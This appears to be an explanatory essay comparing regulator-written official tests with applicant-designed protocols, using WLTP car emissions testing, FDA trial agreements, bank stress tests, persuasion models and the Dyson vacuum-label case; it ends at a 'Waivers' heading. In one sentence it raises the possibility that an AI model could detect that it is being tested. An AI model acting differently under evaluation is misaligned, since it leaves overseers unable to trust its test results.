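# Official Fixed Tests and Tests Designed by the Applicant: from Fuel Economy to AI Evaluation

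## What official tests and applicants' own protocols are

Many products need a regulator's approval before they go on sale, and the approval usually depends on a test. An official test is a procedure that the regulator writes and applies in the same way to every firm. An applicant-designed protocol is a test plan that the firm seeking approval (the applicant) proposes for its own product. The regulator may review, amend or refuse it. Governments use official tests for the fuel use and exhaust emissions of cars, and applicants' protocols for most new medicines. Neither approach is standard yet for advanced AI models.

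A carmaker that wants to sell a new petrol model in the European Union needs type approval, which an authority grants before sale on the basis of tests on sample vehicles. The carmaker does not design these tests. Its official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure comes from the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which replaced the older NEDC procedure from 2017. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2024), an EU regulation and a United Nations regulation set out the WLTP. The same text binds every manufacturer. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a test cycle, which is a fixed trace of speed against time. The European Environment Agency says the procedure is meant both to represent real driving and to produce results that are comparable between vehicles. These aims can conflict, because a test that changed with each car's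 likely use might represent driving better, but its results would not be comparable between cars.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single trial that every blood-pressure drug must go through. A company that wants to sell a new one writes its own protocol, and it can ask the FDA about the plan before paying for the trial. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance for Industry* (2018) describes a procedure in which a company asks the agency to agree to the design and size of a trial. The agreement covers critical elements of the design, such as which patients may enter, the dose, the endpoints (the outcomes used to judge the drug) and the planned analyses. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*, a company that receives a "No Agreement" letter may still run the trial, but with a greater risk that the FDA will find it inadequate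 at the end.

### The parts of a test

Whoever writes a test has to decide what conditions the product will face, which sample to test, what to measure, how to turn the measurements into a result, and where to set the pass mark.

The conditions are the most visible part of a test. For the fuel-economy label on American cars, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes city and highway cycles with heating and air conditioning off, plus a hot test at 95°F and a cold one at 20°F (EPA, *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*). In a drug trial, the conditions include the dose, the length of treatment and the treatment given to the comparison group. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, runs a yearly stress test of large banks against an imaginary recession. In the 2026 version, which the Federal Reserve (2026) made final in February, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices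 fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent.

The sample is easier to overlook. American manufacturers usually test pre-production prototypes, according to the US government's page *How Vehicles Are Tested*, so the tested car is not one that a customer will drive. In a drug trial, the entry criteria determine whether the patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. The quantity measured may also be a proxy for the outcome of interest. A trial can count strokes, or it can measure blood pressure, which is quicker, on the assumption that lower pressure means fewer strokes.

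Scoring can change a result substantially even when the product stays the same. For example, the EPA's usual method for electric cars multiplies laboratory range by 0.7 to allow for cold, air conditioning and hard driving, so a car that runs 200 miles on the highway cycle gets a highway figure of 140. If its corrected city figure is 168, the official range, weighted 55 percent city and 45 percent highway, is 0.55 × 168 + 0.45 × 140, or about 155 miles. With a factor of 0.8, the same car's label would show about 178 miles.

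A pass mark can apply to a firm's average rather than to each product. EU law sets CO2 targets for the average of all the new cars that a manufacturer registers in a year, so there is no figure at which one petrol model fails, and every gram cut from any model's official value helps the firm. Bank stress tests combine a pass mark with a score that has financial consequences. All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June. But the Board also uses the test, in part, to set large banks' capital requirements, so even a bank far above the minimum gains from a better score. The 2026 results are an exception because the Board froze the requirements until 2027. A score with financial consequences gives every firm a reason to put extra effort into the test, not only those near a pass mark.

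A regulator can prescribe some of these parts and leave the rest open, so official tests and applicants' protocols are best thought of as the two ends of a range. The EPA lets makers of electric cars choose between two test sequences, and its rules allow alternatives to the 0.7 factor. The FDA can insist on a particular endpoint while the company chooses nearly everything else.

### Four questions that people run together

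People who complain that an industry "marks its own homework" may mean that the firm wrote the test, that it carried out a test someone else wrote, that it knew the questions beforehand, or that nobody looked at the product again after approval. An arrangement that does well on one of these points can do badly on another.

In American fuel-economy testing, the regulator writes the test, but manufacturers run it on their own vehicles and report the results, of which the EPA confirms about 15 percent. A test can therefore be official in the sense used here even if the government doesn't run it. In its stress tests, by contrast, the Federal Reserve estimates each bank's losses, revenue and capital with its own models. In a drug trial, the company usually writes the plan, pays for the work and organises it, while doctors at many hospitals treat the patients.

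Applicants know in advance what is in both an official test and their own protocol. A firm knows its protocol because it wrote it, and a carmaker knows its official test, down to the speed the car must reach in each second, because a rule that binds firms has to be public. The only exception is a held-out test, whose items stay hidden from applicants until the test runs.

Checks against real use are newer and patchier. New cars in the EU have had to carry on-board fuel meters since 2021. National authorities must also verify official CO2 values on cars already in service, according to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). In the United States, the EPA's laboratory tests both new cars and used ones, which are usually between one and seven years old, according to the EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*. Drug regulators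 collect reports of side effects after approval, but these mainly help detect harm and are less useful for judging whether the drug works as well as it did in the trial. For banks there is hardly anything to check against. The Federal Reserve emphasizes that its scenarios are not forecasts, and only a real recession of similar depth would test the estimates.

| | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Does the firm know it in advance? | Does anyone check it against real use? |
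|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions and fuel use | The regulator | In the US mostly the manufacturer; in Europe a test service that an approval authority appoints | Yes, in full | Yes: on-board meters in the EU, tests of cars in service there and in the US |
| Drug trials | The applicant; the regulator may comment or refuse | The applicant, through hospitals and contractors | Yes, it wrote the plan | Partly, mainly for side effects |
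| Bank stress tests | The central bank | The central bank, with the banks' data | Increasingly | Hardly; a comparable recession is rare |
| AI evaluations | Mostly the developer; outside groups write some | Mostly the developer; outside evaluators for some models | Public test sets yes, held-out ones no | Piecemeal, through reports of incidents |

The large banks in the table are not applicants in the strict sense, since they are already in business when they are tested. The AI row describes practices that can change within months, while the other rows describe mostly settled law.

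The word "increasingly" in the bank row refers to a disputed change. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve Board invited public comment on the models behind the test as well as on its scenarios. The Board made the change final on September 30, 2026, and *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported a vote of 6 to 1. The Board will now ask for comment every year and average each bank's results over two years. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, had argued in February that comment would let the Board correct deficiencies in its models. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the change, warned that the new rules would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar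 transparência e responsabilidade*. Disclosure might have that effect because a bank that knows both the scenario and the model can work out which of its loans reduce its capital most in the test, and hold fewer of them on the test date, whether or not they are actually the riskiest.

### The real-world gap

A test result helps a buyer or a regulator only so far as it predicts what the product will do in ordinary use. For cars there is a standard measure of how far it falls short. The real-world gap is the percentage by which real-world emissions or fuel use exceed the official value:

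real-world gap (%) = (real-world value − official value) ÷ official value × 100

The gap is the difference between a car's on-road and official emissions, divided by the official value. A car with an official value of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre that emits 144 g/km on the road has a gap of 24 ÷ 120, or 20%. Dividing by the on-road value instead would give 16.7%, so the meaning of a quoted gap depends on which convention it follows. The gap can exceed 100%. A car that emits five times its official value has a gap of 400%.

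The gap for a whole fleet also depends on how it is averaged. In the Commission's first set of data from on-board meters, petrol cars had a mean official value of 145.3 g/km and a mean real one of 179.8, a gap of 23.7%. Weighting each car by the distance it had driven reduced the gap for the same cars to 20.4%. The result can also change if the gap is calculated for each car and then averaged, rather than calculated from the fleet's average values. Suppose one car has an official value of 100 and a real one of 150, and a second has 200 for both. Their gaps are 50% and zero, which average 25%, but their average values are 150 and 175, a gap of 16.7%. The Commission compares averages. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, calculate each car's gap first because they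 want to know how realistic the official figure is for a driver. On the European data, this choice changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

A large gap between official and real emissions can be harmless if it is the same for every car and stays constant. If every car exceeded its official value by exactly 20%, buyers could still rank cars correctly and the regulator could multiply by 1.2. The gap does harm when it differs from model to model or grows over time. For example, if the official value of a typical car falls from 120 to 100 g/km over some years while its real emissions stay at 144, the gap grows from 20% to 44%, and the official reduction of 17% reflects no fall in real emissions.

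### Why a gap opens

The test may never have been representative. No laboratory can reproduce everything that affects a car on the road, so the European Commission expected some gap under the WLTP from the start. A single wrong assumption can also create a large gap, as it did for plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or on fuel. Their official emissions value depends on a "utility factor", the share of distance that the regulator expects owners to drive on electricity. Owners charge their cars much less than the regulator assumed, so most of these cars emit several times their official value. A manufacturer can have such a gap without having adapted the car to the test.

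Or the firm may have optimised to the test, meaning it made changes that improve the test result more than they improve performance in use. Much of this is legal. An engineer who knows the required speed for every second can tune the gearbox to exactly those speeds. Where the rules allow a range of temperatures, the laboratory can test at the favourable end.

Manufacturers can also cheat, usually with a defeat device, a design feature that makes emission controls work less well outside test conditions. The best-known case, Volkswagen's diesel cars, came to light in 2015 and became known as "Dieselgate". Discussions of gaps between test and real-world results tend to turn to this scandal. Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy* suggested that the on-board data on fuel use could have repercussions as significant as Dieselgate's. However, the largest gaps in those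 data, the ones for plug-in hybrids, come mainly from the regulator's assumption about charging.

The cause cannot be identified from the percentage alone, and each cause has a different remedy. An unrepresentative test needs rewriting, or at least a correction factor like the EPA's 0.7. Legal optimisation calls for a less predictable test, and cheating calls for inspectors and penalties. A gap that exists from the first day of a new procedure points to the procedure itself. If the gap widens every year while the test stays the same, optimisation is the more likely explanation, though drivers' habits can change too. If a car's emissions jump when testers alter the cycle slightly, its software is worth inspecting. The line between optimisation and cheating is a legal one, and two similar pieces of engineering may fall on opposite sides of it.

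A firm can adapt its product to an official test, but when it designs its own protocol it can adapt the test to the product, for instance by enrolling the patients most likely to benefit. The result may mislead in the same way, but there may be no second figure from which to calculate a gap.

### Three views

One view is that the regulator should write a single test for all firms, because only then can the results be compared and no firm can choose its own test. Another is that the applicant should propose the protocol and the regulator should scrutinise it, because the firm knows its product best and a standard test may miss what is new about it. A third is that regulators should vary the tests, keep part of them secret until the day of testing, and check the results by in-use monitoring, which means measuring products after sale as ordinary people use them.

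The disagreement is largely about facts: how quickly a fixed test stops reflecting real use, whether revising the test solves that problem or only postpones it, how often firms build products that pass without being good, and whether applicants' protocols have a higher false-pass rate (the share of products that should fail but pass) than official tests. Cars, buildings, banks and medicines provide evidence on each point. It is harder to say how much of that evidence applies to AI models, especially because a model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

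## The case for one official test

People who want the regulator to write a single test usually argue first that it makes results comparable. Suppose two carmakers could each choose how to measure CO2. One drives its car at a steady 80 km/h on a mild day and reports 110 g/km. The other drives through a city in winter and reports 140 g/km. Both figures are true, but a buyer can't tell from them which car burns less fuel, and a regulator can't combine them into a meaningful average. If both cars go through the same test, the difference between the figures at least comes from the cars.

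The firm that chose 80 km/h picked, from several honest tests, one that suited its car, and other firms with the same freedom would probably do the same. An official test removes that freedom. It also saves the regulator work. When every applicant brings its own protocol, officials have to judge each test before they can judge the product. They review an official test when they write or revise it, and that review serves every applicant.

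Firms benefit too. A new engine takes years to develop, and a company that knows the test can calculate early whether a design will meet its target. According to the United Nations' *Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure* (2014), the founding text of the WLTP, most manufacturers sell in several regions, and different emission standards in each region are a heavy burden for administration and vehicle design. The UN working group presented its first road map for the new test in 2009, eight years before the EU switched to it. This gave carmakers long notice, but it also meant a long wait for a better test.

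Outsiders can also repeat an official test. Green NCAP, a European consumer programme that rates cars on their environmental performance, uses the official cycle, gear-shift rules, reference fuel and calculation methods in its *WLTC Test Procedure v3.0.0*. A rival firm or a foreign authority could do the same, and the manufacturer would find it hard to blame a surprising result from any of them on a difference in method.

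### How the WLTP works

Two laboratories will get the same figure for the same car only if the regulator has fixed many details of the test. In the WLTP, the first is the car's resistance to motion. On the road, an engine works against air drag and the rolling resistance of the tyres. A car on rollers stands still, so the laboratory has to know how large these forces are on the road and make the rollers reproduce them.

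The usual method is a coast-down. A driver takes the car to high speed on a flat track, puts it in neutral and lets it slow down, while instruments time how long it takes to pass through a series of reference speeds from 130 km/h down to 20 km/h. If a 1,500 kg car takes 7.5 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h, it is losing 0.37 metres per second every second, which means that a force of roughly 560 newtons is holding it back at about 100 km/h. Engineers fit a curve through such points:

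resistance = f0 + f1 × speed + f2 × speed²

The three coefficients describe the car's "road load", which a manufacturer can also measure in a wind tunnel. The two methods should agree. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal that would require their results for the energy needed over the cycle to match within 5 percent for each of three vehicles and within 2 percent on average.

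Next, the laboratory sets the rollers, which apply a braking force that changes with speed. Technicians let the car coast down on them and adjust the force until the car slows as it did on the track. If the rollers resist too little, the engine does less work and the car gets a CO2 figure that is too low, even if the exhaust is measured correctly.

The driver then follows the test cycle on a screen, in a room at 23°C. For ordinary cars the cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers about 23 km. The UN working group built it from driving data that the participating countries supplied, weighted by each region's share of the world's mileage. It cut the recordings into idling periods and "short trips" between stops, recombined the pieces at random into many draft cycles, and chose the draft that best matched certain dynamic properties of the whole data set. Then it altered this draft so that real cars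 could follow it. Cars with weak engines get a gentler version, because they would otherwise spend too much of the test at full throttle. For manual gearboxes, a formula based on the individual car determines when the driver changes gear.

While the car runs, equipment captures all its exhaust and dilutes it with air, holding the total flow constant. Analysers, calibrated with gases of known composition, measure the concentration of CO2 in a sample of the mixture. The concentration and the total volume give the mass of CO2, and the official result is this mass divided by the distance driven. A car that emits 3,000 grams over 23.3 km has an official result of about 129 g/km.

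A plug-in hybrid needs one more step. The laboratory tests it once while it uses up its battery charge and once when the charge is gone, and weights the results by the utility factor (UF), the assumed share of electric driving:

official CO2 = UF × CO2 with charge + (1 − UF) × CO2 without charge

Suppose a car emits 10 g/km with its battery charged and 150 g/km with it depleted. From these same laboratory measurements, a utility factor of 0.8 gives an official value of 38 g/km, and a factor of 0.5 gives 80 g/km. The European Commission has revised the factor in two steps, applying from 2025 and 2027, to bring it closer to real use.

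Manufacturers don't test every combination of wheels, seats and roof rails. European Union (2020) rules group similar cars in an "interpolation family". The manufacturer can test the version that needs the most energy over the cycle and the one that needs the least, and calculate the values for versions in between.

All this makes the result repeatable, but not necessarily realistic. The UN text defines precision as the degree to which repeated measurements agree, so a laboratory's results can be very precise even if the test car's resistance, temperature or charging pattern differs from that of cars on the road. Repeatability is also limited. The UN group wanted laboratories without the latest equipment to be able to run the test, so it accepted wider tolerances than the best facilities would have needed, and a manufacturer may be able to exploit them. The European Union has since added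 rules to reduce what it calls testing flexibilities, including rules on simulation software and on a coasting function used on the rollers.

### One test for many countries

An official test is more useful if several countries accept it. The EU first wrote the WLTP into its own law through *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (European Commission, 2017), and now refers to the UN version, most recently republished as *UN Regulation No. 154* (United Nations, 2026). The Australian Department of Infrastructure (2024) has incorporated the UN text into an Australian vehicle standard. The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement on the reciprocal recognition of approvals (United Nations, 2022), so a carmaker may not need to repeat the whole approval process in each market.

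Harmonisation has been only partial. The UN group left emission limits out of the 2014 text because countries differ in wealth, population density and how strict they want to be. It also noted that a single test temperature could not represent every climate. Regulation 154 still contains two sets of regional requirements, Level 1A and Level 1B, according to a European Union proposal. A country that applies one set need not accept an approval under the other.

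The chemicals industry has gone further than the car industry in sharing test results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. It combines the OECD Test Guidelines, which prescribe how to carry out each kind of safety test, with the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover matters such as calibrating equipment, handling test animals and archiving results. If a company follows both when testing a chemical in one participating country, OECD rules oblige the authorities in all the others to accept the data.

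Japan and Brazil also accept a German laboratory's study of a new solvent, so the company pays for one study instead of the three it might have needed.

The system covers the 38 OECD members and seven other countries. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year, an average of some €7 million per country, and reduces animal testing. The estimate is the OECD's own and counts avoided duplication, so it isn't evidence that the tests predict harm well.

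Countries share data under this system, but each authority can still decide which tests it wants and whether the results are good enough. *OECD Guidelines for the testing of chemicals and related documents*, from Norecopa, a Norwegian body that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, warns against confusing the guidelines with data requirements. The OECD also has to update the guidelines for new products. For nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, it had to work out which guidelines to adapt and where it needed new ones.

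### What the applicant gains by choosing

Letting applicants choose their own tests is a problem even when the regulator is competent and the applicants report the results honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why, using the example of a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to persuade a judge. The same arithmetic applies to an applicant and a regulator.

Suppose a regulator is reviewing 1,000 products, of which 300 are safe. It can't tell which, and it approves a product if the evidence makes safety at least 50 percent likely. Without a test it refuses everything, since each product has only a 30 percent chance of being safe. With a perfect test it approves the 300 safe products.

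An applicant that chooses its own test can do better than either. Its best test passes all 300 safe products and 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. Half of the products that pass are safe, which just meets the regulator's standard. The regulator therefore approves 60 percent of products, and half of those are unsafe. It knows how the test works and why the applicant chose it, so it has not been deceived.

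The applicant can't improve on this. If one more unsafe product passed, 300 of the 601 passing products would be safe, just under half, and the regulator would refuse them all. If the test failed a safe product, the applicant would lose an approval without gaining anything.

The regulator gains nothing from the test. It approves 300 safe products and refuses 400 unsafe ones, so 700 of its 1,000 decisions are right. It would also get 700 right by refusing every product without testing.

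If the regulator writes the test instead, and every safe product passes along with 10 percent of the unsafe ones, the regulator approves 370 products, or 37 percent. Of those, 70 are unsafe, or about 19 percent. The regulator gets 930 decisions right. An imperfect official test can therefore be much better for the regulator than one the applicant designs to suit itself.

The official test may also fail some safe products, for instance because it does not fit a new design. If half of the safe products failed, the official test would be useful only if its false-pass rate were below about 21 percent. Critics of official tests can accept the persuasion model and still argue that official tests usually have this problem in a fast-moving industry.

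### What happens when firms adapt

The 10 percent rate may not last, because once firms know the test, some will find ways to get unsafe products through it. The table shows what happens as more unsafe products pass, assuming every safe product still does.

| Unsafe products that pass | All products that pass, of 1,000 | Unsafe share of those that pass | Right decisions, of 1,000, if the regulator approves every pass |
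|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 19% | 930 |
| 20% | 440 | 32% | 860 |
| 30% | 510 | 41% | 790 |
| 43% (3/7) | 600 | 50% | 700 |
| 50% | 650 | 54% | 650 |

When the false-pass rate reaches 3/7, the regulator does no better with the official test than with one the applicant chose. Above 3/7, a pass no longer justifies approval. A regulator that knew this would refuse every product and make 700 right decisions. A regulator that didn't know would keep approving products that pass, and would do worse than if it had no test. In the persuasion model the regulator always knows the false-pass rate, but firms can adapt to an official test for years before anyone measures the effect.

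### What the model assumes

In the model, the applicant and the regulator both start out believing that 30 percent of products are safe. The applicant can design any test, but it must settle the design before it sees a result, and it reports the result truthfully. The regulator knows the design and interprets the result correctly.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think drug trials come close to meeting the requirement to settle the design in advance. Major medical journals consider a trial only if the company registered it before enrolling patients. The company also submits the design to the FDA beforehand, and departing from it invalidates the study. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an applicant gains nothing from being free to withhold results, as long as the regulator knows which test the applicant ran and can verify whatever it discloses, because the regulator will treat silence as bad news.

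That protection disappears if the regulator doesn't know how many tests the applicant ran. Suppose an unsafe product has a 10 percent chance of passing an honest trial. A firm that runs five independent trials and shows only the best has a 41 percent chance of a pass, and six trials raise the chance to 47 percent, which is above 3/7. A regulator that suspected this might reasonably ignore every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an applicant who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so approvals can't exceed 60 percent unless the regulator is fooled.

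A firm also could not realistically tune a test to pass exactly 3/7 of unsafe products. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that a product can be defined as "safe" if the most informative test available to the applicant would find it safe. The arithmetic then holds, but a product that is safe in this sense may still be harmful.

An applicant may also design the wrong test if it misjudges what the regulator believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty and knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of them. If earlier prosecutors had all chosen their investigations to win as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted would be innocent, and only 20 percent of defendants would be guilty. Similarly, if an applicant designs its test for a regulator who believes that 30 percent of products are safe, and the regulator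 actually believes 20 percent, a pass raises the probability of safety to only 37 percent and the regulator refuses. A cautious applicant would choose a stricter test, which helps the regulator. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses the more general case in which the two sides start from different beliefs, and gives a drug company's choice of animal tests as an example.

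The most serious problem for supporters of official tests is the 50 percent standard, which treats a wrongful approval as no worse than a wrongful refusal. If the regulator required 90 percent confidence that a product was safe, the applicant's best test would pass only about 5 percent of unsafe products. The regulator would approve 333 products, 33 of them unsafe, and get 967 decisions right, more than with the official test at 10 percent. Robertson studies a judge who gives a wrongful conviction more weight than a just verdict, and finds that the prosecutor still benefits from choosing the investigation even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate that aversion. But under such a strict standard the applicant has to offer much better evidence.

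So a strict regulator might not need to write the test, though this may work less well in practice than in the model. The model assumes that tests cost nothing, but a real applicant may not be able to afford, or even design, a test that passes every safe product and only 5 percent of the unsafe ones. The regulator must also keep to its standard when a firm's evidence shows that its product is 60 percent likely to be safe and patients or investors are waiting.

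### When the applicant chooses the sample

Even a firm that accepts the regulator's test may be able to choose what goes into it. It can measure ten cars and submit the best, or give a new drug to the healthiest patients. An official test that prescribes the sample would prevent this. But Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that such selection, though it looks like cheating, can help an evaluator who knows about it.

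They compare an evaluator who sees a random sample with one who sees the same number of results, picked by the applicant as the highest from a larger pool. Picking the highest makes the results higher on average than a random sample's, which the evaluator can correct for if it knows the size of the pool. It also changes how widely the results scatter, and this determines whether the evaluator ends up better or worse informed.

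If the errors in a measurement follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten measurements will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, but it will vary only 0.59 times as much as a single random measurement. An evaluator who subtracts the 1.5 standard deviations therefore gets a more precise estimate than one random measurement would give. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very high values are more common, the best of ten varies 1.24 times as much as a single measurement, and the evaluator is worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection makes no difference when errors follow a Gumbel distribution, helps the evaluator when the upper tail is thinner than the Gumbel's, and hurts when it is thicker.

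The kind of selection also matters. If errors are normally distributed, the evaluator benefits when the applicant shows the best results from a pool of known size, but is worse off when shown only results above some cut-off.

In the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw a couple of subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. This may reveal more about a candidate than a single random subject would, depending on the same condition on the distribution. The economists also consider a researcher who knows how patients would do on the old treatment, gives the new one to those who would do best on the old, and uses those who would do worst as the comparison group. If errors are normally distributed and the treatment helps everyone equally, an evaluator who expects this selection learns more than from a randomised trial.

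Letting the applicant select its results can also save the regulator money. If extra measurements are cheap for the applicant and the errors are, for instance, normally distributed, the regulator can do better with one result picked by the applicant from a large pool than with any random sample it would have to pay to process. It may even want to refuse additional data, because an applicant that can submit only one result has a stronger reason to search hard for a good one.

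These results are an exception to the rule that applicants should never choose their own samples, but they depend on an evaluator who expects the selection and corrects for it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), an earlier version of this work, treats uncertain and unanticipated selection separately. A regulator that mistook the best of ten normal measurements for a random one would overrate the product by 1.5 standard deviations. The regulator also has to know the shape of the errors, which is hardest to establish for a new kind of product.

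A rule about which version of a car to test spares the regulator these calculations. If a manufacturer doesn't use interpolation, one proposed amendment to the WLTP, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R154*, would require it to measure road resistance on the version that needs the most energy over the test cycle. The manufacturer could not then measure a light version with low-resistance tyres and use the result for the other versions.

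## The case for letting the applicant design the test

The firm that makes a product usually knows it better than any official does, because its engineers have watched prototypes fail and know which conditions the design handles well. A regulator has to base an official test on existing products and settle the details years before the next design arrives. Sooner or later a firm will bring a product that the test does not fit. The uniform procedure, which is the main advantage of an official test, then misleads buyers because everyone who follows it gets the same wrong result.

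Suppose a regulator ranks vacuum cleaners by the share of dust they remove from a carpet, and tests them empty. A bagged cleaner removes 80 percent of the dust when its bag is empty and 70 percent when it is half full. A bagless one removes 76 percent in either state. The official test puts the bagged cleaner four points ahead, but in a home, where cleaners are rarely empty, the bagless one can be six points ahead. Ten laboratories could repeat the test and all get the same wrong ranking. The maker of the bagged cleaner would also have little reason to stop it clogging as the bag fills, since that would not change its score.

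Regulators also have to guess which technologies will matter. In 2011 the US Department of Energy decided to test room air conditioners only at full power, on a simulated hot day. One reason, according to its *Notice of Petition for Waiver of LG Electronics USA, Inc* (2018), was that it doubted measuring performance at part load would do much to spread part-load technology. Seven years later LG, a Korean manufacturer, asked for a different test for three models that saved energy mainly by running at part load.

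### How a drug company and the FDA agree on a trial

A company that wants to give an unapproved drug to people in the United States first files an investigational new drug application, which contains its laboratory and animal results and the plan for its first human trial. The trial may start 30 days later unless the FDA stops it with a "clinical hold". Phase 1 trials look for a tolerable dose, and phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works. The FDA usually bases approval on larger phase 3 trials.

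By the end of phase 2, the company has data on its drug that nobody else has, and it normally meets with the FDA to discuss phase 3. The discussion matters most when the plan contains something new, such as an endpoint that earlier trials have not used. The FDA also usually requires this meeting before a Special Protocol Assessment, its advance agreement to a trial's design.

Under the FDA's guidance, the company sends one complete protocol per request, with a statistical plan and specific questions. It has to justify the dose, the comparison group, the length of treatment and the endpoints. If most of the patients will come from other countries, the company should explain why the results would apply to Americans. The FDA aims to answer 90 percent of requests within 45 days. If the company sends unsolicited changes during that time, the FDA ordinarily treats the request as withdrawn, and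 the 45 days start again with the revised version.

The company has to fix the endpoints and the analysis in advance because choosing them afterwards is like running several trials and showing only the best one. By convention, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one outcome. If the company measured five unrelated outcomes and reported only the best, the chance would rise to about 12 percent (1 − 0.975⁵). A company that wants credit for any of five outcomes can instead name them all beforehand and accept a threshold of 0.5 percent for each, which brings the total back to about 2.5 percent. The FDA therefore asks how the company will control the overall rate of false positives, how it will treat missing data, and whether it will analyse the results midway, since each early look gives a useless drug another chance to appear to work.

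The FDA can refuse at several points. It can put a phase 2 or phase 3 trial on hold if the design clearly can't meet the trial's objectives. It can decline to assess a protocol, for instance because the trial has already begun. If it sends a "No Agreement" letter, the company can revise the protocol, ask for a meeting, or go ahead anyway. The FDA can also refuse to approve the drug even if the trial followed an agreed protocol exactly, because the agreement covers only the design of that trial and the FDA judges the whole application.

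Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change the terms of an agreement only with the company's written consent, or if the director of the reviewing division finds that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged. For example, new data might cast doubt on the agreed endpoint, or the company might have left relevant facts out of its request. The director must explain the decision in writing and offer a meeting. A company that makes substantive changes to the protocol on its own loses the FDA's commitment.

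Between 1997 and 2016 the FDA's drug centre issued more than 1,000 agreements and rescinded fewer than 1 percent of them. The FDA attributes this to the diligence of its reviews, but the low rate could also reflect reluctance to reopen an agreement after a company has spent heavily on it.

Even the FDA does not negotiate the design of every test. Companies normally test a drug's shelf life with standard protocols that follow FDA and international guidance, and the agency may decline to assess a conventional protocol. It accepts requests to assess protocols that differ significantly from the standard. Regulators of other products could likewise use official tests for routine questions and applicants' proposals for unusual ones.

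### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

Dyson, a British maker of bagless "cyclonic" vacuum cleaners, went to court in the European Union to challenge an official test that did not fit its product. From September 2014, EU rules required an energy label on vacuum cleaners. The European Commission had specified that laboratories take the measurements for the label with the dust bag or bin empty. Dyson argued that this favoured cleaners with bags, which perform worse as the bag fills.

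The General Court of the European Union (2015) dismissed Dyson's action. Dyson appealed, and in 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sent part of the case back. The General Court then annulled the regulation in *Dyson v Commission* (2018).

The directive that gave the Commission its power to write labels said buyers were to learn how much energy a product consumes "during use", and the case depended on those two words. The Court of Justice read them as meaning actual conditions of use. It also held that the phrase reflected a political choice by the EU's legislators, which the Commission could not set aside. The Commission therefore had to choose a method as close as possible to real use, with the receptacle filled to a certain level. The results also had to be scientifically valid and accurate enough to inform consumers.

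The Commission defended its test as the only valid one. It said that studies by Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical goods, had all found that only tests with an empty receptacle gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson replied that trials in several laboratories had confirmed a test with dust in the receptacle. The General Court did not decide who was right, because the Commission had exceeded its powers by basing the label on tests with an empty receptacle. If no valid test with a partly filled receptacle existed, the court said, the Commission could have proposed a change in the directive. All the information on the label depended on the method, so the court annulled the whole regulation, not just the part about the receptacle.

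The judgment supports the claim that a repeatable official test can still be the wrong one, but it gives less support to tests that applicants design. Dyson had asked for every manufacturer's cleaners to be tested with dust, not for a protocol of its own, and the court did not find that the label had ranked any cleaner wrongly.

Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages, which the General Court refused in 2021. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the appeal, thought the Commission's breach was serious enough to justify compensation, but the judges disagreed. According to the Court of Justice's *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024), the difficulty of interpreting the directive and the technical complexity of the problem could excuse the error. A firm can therefore win a court challenge to an official test and still not be compensated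 for its losses from the years when the test applied.

In November 2023 European Commission officials circulated draft rules for vacuum cleaners. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), which gives their preliminary views, proposes testing with 100 grams of dust per litre of the receptacle's usable volume. Laboratories that had compared results under the new methods found the agreement acceptable. An association of commercial cleaner manufacturers found that a partly filled receptacle lowered dust pick-up from carpets by only 1.4 percentage points on average. Reducing the number of strokes over the carpet from five to three had a larger effect, 5.6 percent.

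So testing with an empty receptacle may have distorted the results less than one would expect after five years of litigation. But Dyson had complained about differences between designs, which an average can hide. If half of the models lost three points and the other half lost none, the average loss would be 1.5 points.

The draft label would show energy use but not cleaning performance. It had not become law by June, when the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) described the label's return as "in preparation". Vacuum cleaners have now had no EU energy label for almost eight years. Even an imperfect label might have been better for buyers who wanted to compare electricity use.

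### Waivers

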